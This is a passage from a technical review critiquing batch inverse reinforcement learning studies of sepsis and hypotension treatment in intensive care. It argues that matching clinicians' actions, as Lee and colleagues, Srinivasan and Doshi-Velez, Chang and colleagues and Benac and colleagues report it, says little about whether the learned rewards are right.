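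Klein and colleagues prove a theorem that connects action matching to the reward. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the classifier's error rate on expert states, which is one minus its action matching. If the estimated totals are exact, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}}\big[V^*_\theta(s) - V^E_\theta(s)\big] \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_c\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the value the expert loses, under the learned reward, by not following the best policy for that reward. $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $C$, which is at least 1, measures how far other policies can move the state distribution away from the expert's. High matching therefore implies that the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, but the previous section showed that the expert is also nearly optimal under many wrong rewards. Klein and colleagues discuss one of these, the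 zero reward. They point out that training is very unlikely to return it, because a classifier with $\theta = 0$ would choose at random, but this argument does not rule out the others.

The bound is also loose. It comes to at least $3{,}960\,R_{\max}$ at 80% matching with the discount factor of 0.99 that Lee and colleagues used for sepsis. No two policies can differ in value by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing until matching exceeds about 99%. The theorem also applies only to SCIRL's classifier, not to a DQN policy.

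The theorem also requires the totals for actions the expert did not take, which Klein and colleagues had little hope of estimating from the expert's behaviour alone. They instead assume that a different action only delays the expert by one step, so its totals are $\gamma$ times those of the expert's action. The classifier then scores the expert's action highest in every logged state where $\theta \cdot \mu^E(s,a_E)$ is positive. A constant reward of 1 makes this product positive everywhere, so the classifier matches 100% of the training actions. Lee and colleagues considered the assumption too strong for their tasks and used LSTD-μ to estimate SCIRL's totals.

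### A clone with the same score

The sepsis data cover 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the intensive care database. Lee and colleagues divided each stay into up to 20 four-hour steps. The state has 46 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and other treatments such as fluids and ventilation. The five possible actions are no vasopressor and four dose levels set by the quartiles of the doses in the data. Lee and colleagues gave LSTD-μ and SCIRL the same TRIL warm start as their own method.

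| Method | Learns a reward | Top choice matches | Clinician's dose in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIL alone | No | 80 ± 2% | 91 ± 1% |
| TRIL with DSFN | Yes | 79 ± 5% | 90 ± 3% |
| LSTD-μ | Yes | 39 ± 4% | 69 ± 3% |
| SCIRL | Yes | 36 ± 5% | 61 ± 4% |
| Imitation without the next-state term | No | 29 ± 5% | 58 ± 4% |
| Random | No | 20 ± 1% | 49 ± 6% |

TRIL scored 80% before any reward was learned, and reward learning left the score essentially unchanged. The largest improvement in the table, from 29% to 80%, came from adding next-state prediction to behaviour cloning. The table has no row for the simplest rule, always predicting the most common dose. If clinicians gave no vasopressor in more than a fifth of the steps, always predicting no drug would beat random guessing, possibly by a wide margin.

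Lee and colleagues interpreted the tie between TRIL and DSFN as a success because DSFN had the harder task. They stated that the warm start is not IRL, and they took a match by DSFN to mean that it had found a reward that "produces the expert policy under a MDP instead of purely mimicking it". Their argument has merit because, although the loop begins with the clone, each later policy comes from a DQN trained on the current reward, and a bad enough reward should make that DQN choose different actions from the clinicians.

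However, a DQN trained only on an expert's log can rank the expert's actions highest for reasons unrelated to the reward. Suppose it stores a separate Q-value for each state and action, all starting at zero, and the reward is 1 everywhere. Training raises only the Q-values of the logged actions, so the policy matches the expert in every logged state, even though a constant reward contains no information. With a reward of −1 everywhere, the Q-values of the logged actions fall below zero and the policy matches none of them. The effect could be much weaker in a neural network trained on real patient data, because the network shares weights between actions. Lee and colleagues did not measure it.

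The scores of LSTD-μ and SCIRL are better evidence that the reward-learning stage matters. Both methods had the same warm start but agreed with clinicians less than half as often as TRIL, so starting from the clone does not guarantee a high score. But they also differ from TRIL in more than the reward. LSTD-μ used a linear model to estimate the totals and a linear planner, so its low score may reflect the planner rather than the reward. SCIRL relied on the same linear estimates.

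Lee and colleagues also tried DSFN without TRIL on the sepsis data, but it did not converge, and they concluded that a warm start is essential for a task this complex. The study therefore has no score for reward learning that did not start from a policy trained to imitate the clinicians.

Lee and colleagues accept that TRIL alone may be enough if the only goal is to imitate clinicians under fixed conditions. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) had asked when IRL is worthwhile, since someone must still solve a planning problem to get a policy from the reward. Lee and colleagues see its benefit in understanding clinicians' motives and coping with changed conditions. They also offered the learned reward as a starting point for designing rewards in later sepsis research, where other researchers had written one by hand. All of these uses depend on the reward, and TRIL's 80% action matching does not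 measure the reward's quality.

### Features learned by cloning

The reward also depends on the clone through the features it uses, $\phi(s)$, which TRIL trained to predict the clinicians' doses and the patient's next state. If each dose level had its own weights on $\phi(s)$, the reward could nearly reproduce the clone's predictions, much like the log-policy reward in the previous section.

The features that Lee and colleagues describe are more restrictive. Because they append the dose indicators to $\phi(s)$, the reward splits into two parts:

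$$R(s,a) = u \cdot \phi(s) + b_a$$

The first part depends only on the patient and the second only on the dose. This rules out the most direct copying, since the reward can't favour a high dose for one patient and no dose for another. But the reward can still reflect the clinicians' choices indirectly. The features contain whatever helps to predict the dose, so $u \cdot \phi(s)$ can approximate how much vasopressor clinicians tend to give a patient like this. A reward that is low for patients whom clinicians treat heavily will look like a sensible measure of illness, whatever the clinicians were trying to achieve.

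The split also complicates the study's evidence that the reward makes medical sense. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against blood pressure, heart rate and platelet count, with one curve for a high dose and one for no drug. The high dose had the higher reward at low blood pressure, high heart rate and low platelet count, which are typical of septic shock, while no drug had the higher reward when blood pressure was stable. A practising intensivist confirmed that the pattern was reasonable.

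This check has some value because the intensivist's knowledge comes from outside the log. It could expose a reward that favours withholding vasopressors from patients in shock. But under the formula above, the rewards for the two doses differ by $b_{\text{high}} - b_{\text{none}}$ for every patient, so the preferred dose cannot change as blood pressure recovers. The curves may average over different patients, those who received the drug and those who did not, or the experiment may have used features other than those the paper describes. In the first case, the plots partly show which patients clinicians treated. The intensivist would probably have found a plot of TRIL's dose probabilities just as sensible, since clinicians do give more vasopressor when blood pressure is low.

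### Stopping on the score that is later reported

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces a series of policies, and the last is not always the best. Lee and colleagues had no simulator in which to run them all and choose the best, and they knew that their estimates of the feature totals might be biased. They found agreement with the expert's actions on validation data useful for deciding when to stop. Their published algorithm stops when the policy's feature totals are close enough to the expert's or when its action error on validation data is low enough.

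The preprint gives more detail for the simulated tasks, where the loop runs for at most 10 iterations. It ends early if the margin in feature totals reaches 0.1 or if validation accuracy changes by less than 5% between consecutive iterations. Lee and colleagues explain that the loop may diverge because batch learning has no other way to correct it against the truth, and that the accuracy rule helped keep it stable.

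With a warm start, the 5% rule can end the search very early. Suppose the clone scores 80% and the first policy trained on a learned reward scores 79%. If the clone counts as the previous iteration, the loop stops there. If that policy had scored 50%, the loop would have gone on to another reward. The rule therefore tends to accept a reward whose policy scores about the same as the clone. In practice, the loop usually converged in fewer than five iterations.

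The published rule selects for agreement more directly because it requires a low action error. Suppose a loop proposes meaningless rewards, and the DQN's policies for them match between 40% and 80% of doses, with every value in that range equally likely. If the loop stops once a policy matches at least 75% of doses, each reward has a one in eight chance of passing, and about 74% of runs would end within 10 iterations with a good score and a meaningless reward.

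Scoring the chosen policy on new patients would not reveal the problem. Separate test data correct for the possibility that the best of several policies suited the validation patients by luck, but luck matters little in a study of this size. A fifth of the patients is about 3,580 people, and even if each counted as a single decision, the standard error of an 80% score would be 0.7 percentage points. The policies that pass in the imagined loop do agree with clinicians at least 75% of the time, so they would do so on test patients too. The test would confirm this agreement without showing whether the reward contributed to it.

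The published version describes a split into training, validation and test patients, but refers to the data behind its results as both the validation dataset and test data. This ambiguity is a minor issue, because a clean test set would make the 79% a more reliable estimate of agreement but not better evidence about the reward.

Passing the stopping rule can still be informative about a reward if meaningless rewards rarely pass. If only one in a thousand meaningless rewards reached 75%, 10 attempts would produce a false success about 1% of the time. The study did not estimate how often the procedure would reach that score with a meaningless reward.

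### Near-expert returns in simulation

The study's strongest results come from three simulated control tasks, where the true reward is known. Mountaincar involves driving a car with a weak engine up a hill, Cartpole involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot involves swinging a jointed arm upwards. Lee and colleagues trained an expert for each task and recorded 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes of its behaviour. They then learned from the recordings without access to the simulator, which they used afterwards only to measure the true reward the resulting policies earned.

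Their policies came close to the expert's returns with about a tenth of the data that the other batch IRL methods needed. This is much better evidence than action matching on a log, because returns depend on the states the policy itself leads to. A mistake like the one that leaves the lane car on the verge would have lowered the returns. The results show that the whole procedure can produce policies with little regret.

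But TRIL alone earned similar returns, so here too a model without a reward did about as well. The tests also ran under the same conditions as the recordings, where many wrong rewards lead to good behaviour. In Cartpole, the true reward is 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so Lee and colleagues could have compared the learned reward with it directly, or trained a new policy on the learned reward after changing the length of the pole. They instead reported returns in the original tasks. In the published version, they explain that they were looking for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, not the expert's true reward.

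In the same version, Lee and colleagues are more cautious than in the preprint about what the method can establish. They acknowledge that many rewards explain the same demonstrations and that the learned reward is not guaranteed to match the expert's. They claim at most that the learned reward leads to a policy whose value is close to that of the expert's policy. They measured that value for the simulated tasks, but for sepsis they had only action agreement on recorded states, which does not establish even this weaker claim.

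### The missing dummy reward

The study did not run the same procedure with a dummy reward, a control that Klein and colleagues had already used in testing SCIRL. Their expert drove on a busy simulated highway, with a reward that favoured speed, penalised leaving the road, and penalised collisions more heavily. As a lower baseline, they drew random reward weights over the same features and computed the best policy for those weights. They noted that in an earlier version of the driving problem, the features were so informative that random positive weights led to acceptable driving. Good driving in that version was therefore little evidence that a method had learned the right weights.

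For sepsis, the simplest version would keep TRIL's features, the log and the DQN's settings, and replace only the final reward weights $w$. The replacements could be zero, several random vectors of the same length as $w$, and $-w$, which reverses the reward. If the random rewards also led to about 79% matching, the score would contain almost no information about $w$. If they led to 30% while the learned reward still led to 79%, the match would depend on the learned weights, although other wrong rewards might do equally well. The outcome is hard to predict because offline methods sometimes perform well with dummy rewards.

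Lee and colleagues could test the effect of early stopping by rerunning the whole loop with new random weights in each iteration, applying the usual stopping rule, and counting how often the loop ends with a score near 79%. Replacing only the final weights would not test this effect. The rerun would need to include each random vector with both signs, because the sign alone can determine whether a DQN favours the logged actions, as with the constant rewards of 1 and −1. None of this requires new patients or a simulator.

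## Low blood pressure in intensive care: similar accuracy, different rewards

Clinicians treat hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, with fluids, vasopressors or both. They disagree on how to apply the existing guidelines, so researchers have used batch IRL to infer their goals. Two studies learned rewards from hypotension records in MIMIC-III, the database that Lee and colleagues used for sepsis. In both, a cloned policy with no reward scored about as well as the models that learned one. In the later study, policies based on two different rewards matched clinicians' actions nearly equally well, but one of the rewards gave higher values to patients in deeper comas.

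### A clone that outscored both reward models

*Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) used the records of 16,502 patients, divided into half-hour steps. Each action combined one of five vasopressor levels with one of five fluid levels, giving 25 possible actions.

They adapted the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the clinicians' decisions and their results from those of the current policy. The policy then trains on a reward taken from the discriminator's output, and the two steps alternate until the discriminator can no longer tell the sources apart. The reward consists of $g(s)$, which depends only on the patient's state, and a shaping term that absorbs the effects of the dynamics.

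Fu and colleagues ran each new policy in a simulator, whereas Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used a nearest-neighbour model. To simulate treatment $a$ in state $s$, the model finds the most similar recorded states in which clinicians gave $a$ and uses the next recorded state of one of those patients. If too few similar patients received $a$, it searches more widely or uses the closest alternative treatment, so the policy may learn from the effects of a treatment it did not choose. This is most likely for policies far from clinical practice, which is partly why the method began with a warm start from a cloned policy.

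One version of the method used an ordinary neural network for $g(s)$. The other used a network that works like a decision tree, so that clinicians could read the result. This second network divides five measurements into low, medium and high, learns the cut-offs, and gives a reward to each of the $3^5 = 243$ combinations. The measurements are mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen).

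On held-out patients, the clone, which has no reward, matched 73.69% of the clinicians' actions. The unrestricted reward matched 71.08%, and the readable reward, which a clinician can check, matched 64.43%. Both reward models started from the clone, so reward learning lowered the score. The scores alone don't show whether this happened because the rewards are wrong, because five measurements are too few, or because the nearest-neighbour model misjudged the effects of treatment.

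The two rewards also differ greatly in form. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez fitted a decision tree with 243 leaves to the unrestricted reward, and its root-mean-square error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1.

### How often clinicians do nothing

An accuracy of 73.69% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each action is. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez describe the actions in their data as hugely imbalanced and warn that overall accuracy is not the full picture, but they do not give the share of the most common action. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports these shares for a related group of 15,653 hypotension stays from MIMIC-III. Clinicians gave no treatment in 83% of hourly steps, vasopressors alone in 12%, fluids alone in 3% and both in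 2%.

A rule that never treats anyone would match 83% of those decisions. A model that is right in 90% of the untreated hours and 60% of the treated ones is much more informative about when patients need treatment, but it scores only $0.83 \times 0.9 + 0.17 \times 0.6 = 84.9\%$.

The 83% does not carry over directly to the earlier study, which had different patients, shorter steps and more treatment levels. A competent clone should be at least as accurate as a rule that always chooses the most common action, so that action probably accounts for no more than about 74% of the steps in that study. If its share is 70%, the clone beats the rule by less than four percentage points, and the readable reward's policy does worse than the rule. If its share is 30%, all three models have learned a good deal about treatment.

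Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez checked for this problem with confusion matrices, which count how often the model chose each treatment when clinicians chose a given one. Both reward models had strong diagonals, where the two choices agree, and most errors were off by one dose level for one of the two treatments. The policies therefore respond to the patient's condition, since a constant rule would put every count in a single column. They did worst on high doses, which clinicians presumably give to some of the sickest patients. The study has no matrix for the clone, so it is unclear whether reward learning improved predictions of the rarer treatments.

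### An intensivist reads the reward

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the readable reward to a practising intensivist. The reward was lowest for patients with low blood pressure, low urine output and a high heart rate, and highest for patients who were stable on these measures. The intensivist confirmed that vasopressors and fluids are given to raise blood pressure and urine output. The reward's trends for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also fitted his idea of better health, although these treatments don't target those measures directly. The cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The cut-off for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might make sense as a level to avoid, since a clinician might act at 55 to prevent a fall to 47.

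He was less convinced by the middle of the range, where the reward sometimes penalised poor creatinine levels more than poor blood pressure. Vasopressors and fluids can do little about creatinine, so clinicians are unlikely to choose them mainly to improve it. The order of the combinations with small or intermediate rewards also changed when Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez repeated the training, while the combinations with extreme rewards stayed much the same.

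The review therefore found a real weakness that the accuracy score could not reveal. It is weaker evidence that the extreme rewards are the clinicians' goals. Any reasonable measure of illness would rank low blood pressure and low urine output near the bottom, even if the measure were unrelated to treatment decisions. Clinicians also helped to choose the five measurements, which made a medically irrelevant reward unlikely. The intensivist's explanation for the cut-off of 47 is plausible, but he gave it after seeing the number. Asking him for his cut-offs first would have been a stricter test.

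The middle of the range matters for planning with the reward, because few treatment decisions are between a healthy patient and one in shock. A planner has to decide, for example, whether a small improvement in blood pressure is worth the risk of more fluid, and the answer could change from one training run to the next. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez accept that other readable rewards may also reproduce the clinicians' policy, and they offer theirs as a starting point for clinicians to inspect and correct.

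Clinical notes may not help much with this inspection. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from their algorithm's recommendations. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for specific actions.

### A penalty for departing from the clone

Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, also used adversarial IRL, but their reward depends on what a treatment is expected to achieve. Their method, counterfactual adversarial IRL (CAIRL), predicts the patient's condition two hours after each possible treatment and gives a reward to that predicted condition. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* had taken a similar approach with a linear reward. Chang and colleagues preferred a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds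 up one curve per measurement:

$$g(s') = f_0 + f_1(s'_1) + f_2(s'_2) + \dots + f_D(s'_D)$$

A curved reward can rise as blood pressure approaches the normal range and fall above it, while a linear reward can only keep rising or keep falling. The data covered 9,404 stays and 16 possible actions, each combining one of four fluid levels with one of four vasopressor levels.

To stabilise training, they added BC regularisation, a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{BC})$ for differences between the current policy $\pi$ and a cloned policy $\pi_{BC}$. The weight $\lambda$ started at 10 and fell linearly to zero over the first 50 of 100 training epochs.

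An idealised case shows how such a penalty affects action matching. Suppose the Q-values in a state are known and fixed. The best policy there maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{BC}(a \mid s)}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

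$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{BC}(a \mid s)} + 1\Big) + \nu = 0$$

and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{BC}(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this short proof for a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, the formula has the same form, but $Q$ must also include later rewards and penalties, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) explains.

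With a reward of zero, the Q-values are equal and the policy is the same as the clone. Suppose the clone assigns a probability of 0.8 to the expert's action and 0.2 to one alternative, while the learned reward is higher by 1 for the alternative.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Probability of the expert's action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.4% |
| 1 | 59.5% |
| 0.72 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |

Action matching looks only at the top choice, so at any weight above about 0.72 this state counts as a match, although the reward favours the other treatment. In general, the expert's action stays on top as long as the reward's preference for the alternative is smaller than

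$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi_{BC}(a_E \mid s)}{\pi_{BC}(a' \mid s)}$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's action and $a'$ the alternative. At a weight of 10, the learned reward would have to favour the alternative by 13.9 to change the match. All rewards below that limit get the same score in this state.

Chang and colleagues also used an entropy bonus. Adding one with weight $\alpha$ to the idealised problem makes the policy more random but leaves this limit unchanged. Their training differs from the idealised problem because they apply the penalty to the network that estimates the Q-values, where it trades off against the errors in those estimates. A weight of 10 in their code is therefore not directly comparable to $\lambda = 10$ in the table.

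The limit also depends on how confident the clone is. Rudner, Lu and colleagues found that common kinds of cloned policy become more confident in states far from the demonstrations, where their predictions are poor (*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, 2022). For policies that choose a number, such as a motor force, the penalty includes the squared difference between the two policies' average choices, divided by twice the clone's variance. A difference of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if the clone's standard deviation is 1, and 50 if it is 0.1. The penalty can therefore be strongest where the clone's predictions are least reliable. Rudner and colleagues studied continuous actions and policies that kept learning in the environment, so the effect may differ for 16 treatments and a fixed log.

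### What decay to zero repairs

Unlike a constant penalty, a penalty whose weight falls to zero eventually removes the clone from the objective. The policy would then become the best one for the learned reward, wherever it started, given accurate Q-values for every treatment and enough further training. The overconfident clone would also stop pulling the policy towards bad choices in unfamiliar states.

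The network still starts the second half of training with the weights it learned in the first. The earlier penalty therefore acts like a warm start, and the limited data may not be enough to correct its effect. The discriminator has also spent half its training on policies kept close to the clone.

The choice of the final model could also undo the penalty's decay. Chang and colleagues split the patients 60-20-20 into training, validation and test sets and searched at random for the best settings. They name early stopping as a possible source of good accuracy, but they don't say in the paper or its supplement which score they used to select the final settings or epoch. If they used validation accuracy, the chosen model could come from an epoch when the penalty was still active, such as epoch 25, when its weight was 5.

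The full GAM version of CAIRL matched 74.7% of actions. Without the BC regularisation penalty, it matched 12.9%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing among 16 actions. Removing any of the other components tested lowered the match rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The 62-point gap between the runs with and without the penalty suggests that the second half of training did not erase the penalty's influence.

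The learned reward may still have had an effect. Without the penalty, training may have gone wrong early and never recovered, which would also have changed the reward. A more direct test would keep the penalty and its decay but fix the reward at zero. All treatments would then be about equally good in the second half, and the entropy bonus should push a policy free of the clone's influence towards random choices and a score near 6%. If the policy stayed near the clone's score, the decay would not have removed that influence.

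### Seven models within three percentage points

Chang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to compare the clone with six reward models. The AIRL versions base the reward on the patient's current state, and the CAIRL versions base it on the predicted next state.

| Model | Form of reward | Actions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 72.0 ± 1.0% |
| AIRL | Linear | 74.1 ± 0.4% |
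| AIRL | GAM | 74.2 ± 0.9% |
| AIRL | Neural network | 73.8 ± 0.5% |
| CAIRL | Linear | 74.8 ± 0.4% |
| CAIRL | GAM | 74.7 ± 0.3% |
| CAIRL | Neural network | 74.4 ± 0.4% |

All six reward models beat the clone, and the GAM version of CAIRL also did so consistently with smaller training sets. Reward learning may help prediction, but the clone was a different kind of network from the policies, which could account for a gap of two or three points. The policies' inputs also included the patient's most recent treatments. Clinicians often continue a treatment they have started, so repeating the last one might score well, but the study does not report a score for that rule.

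The linear and GAM versions of CAIRL are almost equally accurate, but their rewards differ on which patient states are good. The linear reward rises as systolic blood pressure falls, although the purpose of treating hypotension is to raise it. It also rises with higher lactate, deeper coma and lower urine output, and it keeps rising with body temperature without limit. The GAM reward changes in the medically expected direction with blood pressure, lactate, consciousness and urine output, and it peaks at a normal temperature.

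The two policies also treat patients differently. The linear one prescribes only fluids, never vasopressors. If this is also true of its top choices in the logged states, clinicians gave vasopressors in at most about a quarter of the two-hour windows, because the policy misses all of those and still matches 74.8% of windows. A model can evidently omit one of the two main treatments and still rank at the top of the table.

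Chang and colleagues suggest that the linear reward has the wrong signs because it fits straight lines to curved relationships and compensates by reversing the signs of correlated measurements. One wrong sign is therefore not conclusive. If mean and systolic pressure rise and fall together, a reward of +2 per unit for one and −1 for the other still increases with blood pressure overall. But the linear reward has so many reversed signs, along with an odd pattern of treatment, that this explanation is not reassuring. The GAM's curves call for the same caution, since any of them may partly reflect the effect of another measurement.

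The GAM reward also has faults. It gives high values to a systolic pressure around 200, low blood oxygen and a heart rate of 20, and its policy gives both treatments more often and in higher doses than clinicians do. Chang and colleagues describe the high values for systolic pressure and low blood oxygen as likely artefacts of the model. They compared the curves mainly with normal ranges from public medical sources, which describe a healthy person and may not match clinicians' targets for these two treatments. The comparison is good evidence against the linear reward, but weaker evidence that the GAM reward is the clinicians' own.

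The discriminator's training helps explain how such different rewards can have similar accuracy. The discriminator compares logged decisions with simulated ones that start from the same logged states. If the predictions of the next state are accurate, its ideal output is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. By design, its output is also the reward plus shaping minus $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the reward plus shaping should equal $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the log-policy reward from the lane example, whatever policy is being trained. Restricting the reward to curves or straight lines in the next state prevents an exact copy, and any medical meaning in the reward depends on that restriction being right.

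Chang and colleagues also conclude from their results that test accuracy "does not directly translate to how good the learned reward is", and that BC regularisation and early stopping can produce good accuracy on their own. They recommend rewards that experts can inspect and correct.

Hand-written rewards can be just as hard to distinguish by the behaviour they produce. Zhang and colleagues wrote three rewards for treating hypotension, based respectively on blood pressure, estimated risk of death and 30-day survival. They computed the best policy for each in 19 types of situation where clinicians disagreed about treatment. The three policies were largely similar, which the researchers took as a sign that their recommendations were robust. But the similarity also means that an IRL method could learn little from a log of such a policy about which of the three rewards it optimised.

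### Equal returns in a sepsis simulator

Chang and colleagues also used a simplified sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and eight treatments, where they could choose the true reward. They generated 5,000 trajectories from the optimal policy, learned rewards from them, and measured how much true reward the resulting policies earned. They also shifted and rescaled the learned reward to best fit the true reward, then measured the distance between the two curves.

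| True reward and discount factor | Model | True return | Expert's return | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved, 0.5 | GAM, AIRL | −0.357 | −0.356 | 0.421 |
| Curved, 0.5 | GAM, CAIRL | −0.357 | −0.356 | 0.345 |
| Linear, 0.5 | Linear, CAIRL | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.343 |
| Linear, 0.5 | GAM, CAIRL | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.195 |
| Linear, 0.9 | Linear, AIRL | 1.690 | 1.708 | 0.051 |
| Linear, 0.9 | Linear, CAIRL | 1.698 | 1.708 | 0.016 |

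Within each pair, the returns are equal or nearly equal, but one reward is further from the truth. In the second pair, the true reward was linear, so the linear model had the correct form. It still learned the wrong sign for glucose, yet its policy earned 99% of the expert's return. Even running the policy can therefore fail to reveal a reversed sign. The low discount factor probably contributes, because at 0.5 a reward five steps ahead counts for only 3% of its value.

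The distance is also an imperfect measure. It weights each value of a measurement by how often it occurs in the expert's data, so errors in rare conditions have little effect on it. A greater distance also does not always mean worse behaviour after conditions change, and Chang and colleagues did not test behaviour after such a change.

When the true reward was curved and the discount factor was 0.9, running the policy did reveal the linear reward's flaw. The true reward for glucose was highest at the middle of five levels and fell equally on both sides, so its best straight-line fit is flat if all levels are equally common. The linear version of CAIRL earned −6.449, compared with −0.894 for the GAM version and −0.883 for the expert. The linear method from *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* earned even less, −7.637.

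The linear and GAM versions tied on the hospital data, unlike in the simulator. In the simulator, Chang and colleagues computed the exact best policy for each learned reward, without a clone, and that policy's actions affected which states came next. A wrong reward could therefore lead to bad treatment and a lower return. The hospital score, however, came from a policy trained with BC regularisation and tested only on the states that clinicians had produced.

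### Information missing from the record

Hospital records also omit things that clinicians saw. In Benac and colleagues' example of a database without blood pressure, doctors who are always right appear to be wrong a quarter of the time. Conventional IRL also infers a misleading reward, under which the more common treatment is better for every patient.

Missing information can also reverse a reward that depends on predicted outcomes. Suppose a group of patients all have a recorded blood pressure of 60, but 70% of them look severely ill in ways the database does not record. Without treatment, the severely ill patients' pressure would fall by 20 to reach 40. A vasopressor adds 15, so they end up at 55 instead. Clinicians treat all of them and none of the others, whose pressure stays at 60. Because treated patients in the log end up 5 lower than untreated ones, a model trained on it predicts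 that the drug lowers blood pressure by 5.

With that model, rewarding higher blood pressure produces a policy of not treating, which matches 30% of the clinicians' decisions, while rewarding lower blood pressure produces a policy of treating, which matches 70%. Choosing by accuracy therefore selects the reversed reward over the correct one.

Chang and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this kind of bias, which arises because sicker patients receive more treatment. They stated that the correction requires the record to include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, so it can't account for an unrecorded illness. This bias is unlikely to explain the difference between their linear and GAM rewards, since both relied on the same approach to predicting outcomes, but it could affect either reward.

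Benac and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much relevant information might be missing. They assume that the clinicians acted nearly optimally and look for the smallest change to each patient's reward that would make the recorded decisions look that way. The reward for patient $n$, with recorded state $x$ and action $a$, is

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

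Here $\bar r$ is a reward shared by all patients. Each $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is close to 1 when the patient's state $x$ is near a reference point $\mu_k$ and falls towards zero as the state moves away from it. Each $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward of treatment $a$ near $\mu_k$ for patient $n$ only.

The method first learns $\bar r$ by ordinary IRL with all the adjustments set to zero. It then freezes $\bar r$ and fits the adjustments, with a penalty that keeps them small and few. A second penalty keeps the model's estimates unchanged when the adjustments are zero, so any improvement has to come from the adjustments. The estimate of missing information is the average total size of the adjustments per patient.

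In simulated navigation tasks, this estimate rose with the number of independent hidden facts, as it should. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined a single left-or-right choice, 1.1 when the same fact determined two choices, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts. In a cancer treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's condition from the model.

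They then applied the method to 1,684 intensive care stays with hypotension from MIMIC-IV, with different amounts of the record available to the model.

| Information available | Ordinary IRL matches | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 clinical variables and the time | 63.22% | 89.41% | 5.63 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.24% | 90.66% | 13.56 |
| Time only | 54.79% | 90.21% | 13.66 |

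In the first column of scores, a model given only the time matches 54.79% of decisions, though it can do little more than choose the most common treatment for that hour. Using the full record adds only 8.4 percentage points to this base rate.

With the adjustments, the model that uses only the time matches slightly more decisions than the one that uses the whole record. This is possible because the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own recorded treatments, so the 90% does not measure how well the model would predict decisions for a new patient. Benac and colleagues compare the 90% favourably with earlier scores of 50% to 60% on the same task, but the comparison is fair only if those methods could also adjust to each patient's treatments. The models do differ in the size of their adjustments, which are more than twice as large without the clinical variables.

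Even with the full record, the adjustments remain substantial at 5.63. Benac and colleagues note that clinicians may have relied on bedside assessments that the database does not contain. The adjustments could also reflect differences in doctors' habits, since a patient whose doctor prefers fluids looks much like one with an unrecorded reason to receive them. The method attributes the mismatch to missing information because it assumes that the doctors are nearly optimal. A hospital that wants to audit its clinicians can't make that assumption, because the audit is meant to find out whether they acted well.

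## AVRIL: a policy and a reward trained together, with only the policy scored

The methods for sepsis and hypotension trained their policies on the learned reward, although a cloned policy also influenced the result. Approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL) trains a policy and a reward together. The policy learns mainly from the likelihood of the clinicians' actions, as in behaviour cloning, and the reward network has no direct part in choosing actions. The reported action-matching results measure how well that policy reproduces the clinicians' actions.

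### One objective for two networks

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL to make Bayesian IRL practical for hospital data. Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, so Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over them. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward is before any data, and updates it to a posterior. The update assumes that an expert with reward $R$ chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable expert. Earlier methods sampled thousands of candidate rewards and solved a planning problem for each, which would take far too long with intensive care records.

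AVRIL avoids the planning by training two networks at once. The Q-network, with weights $\theta$, produces a value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each action. The reward network, with weights $\phi$, produces a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, so the posterior $q_\phi$ for each reward is a normal distribution. For each logged step, with state $s$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and next action $a'$, training maximises

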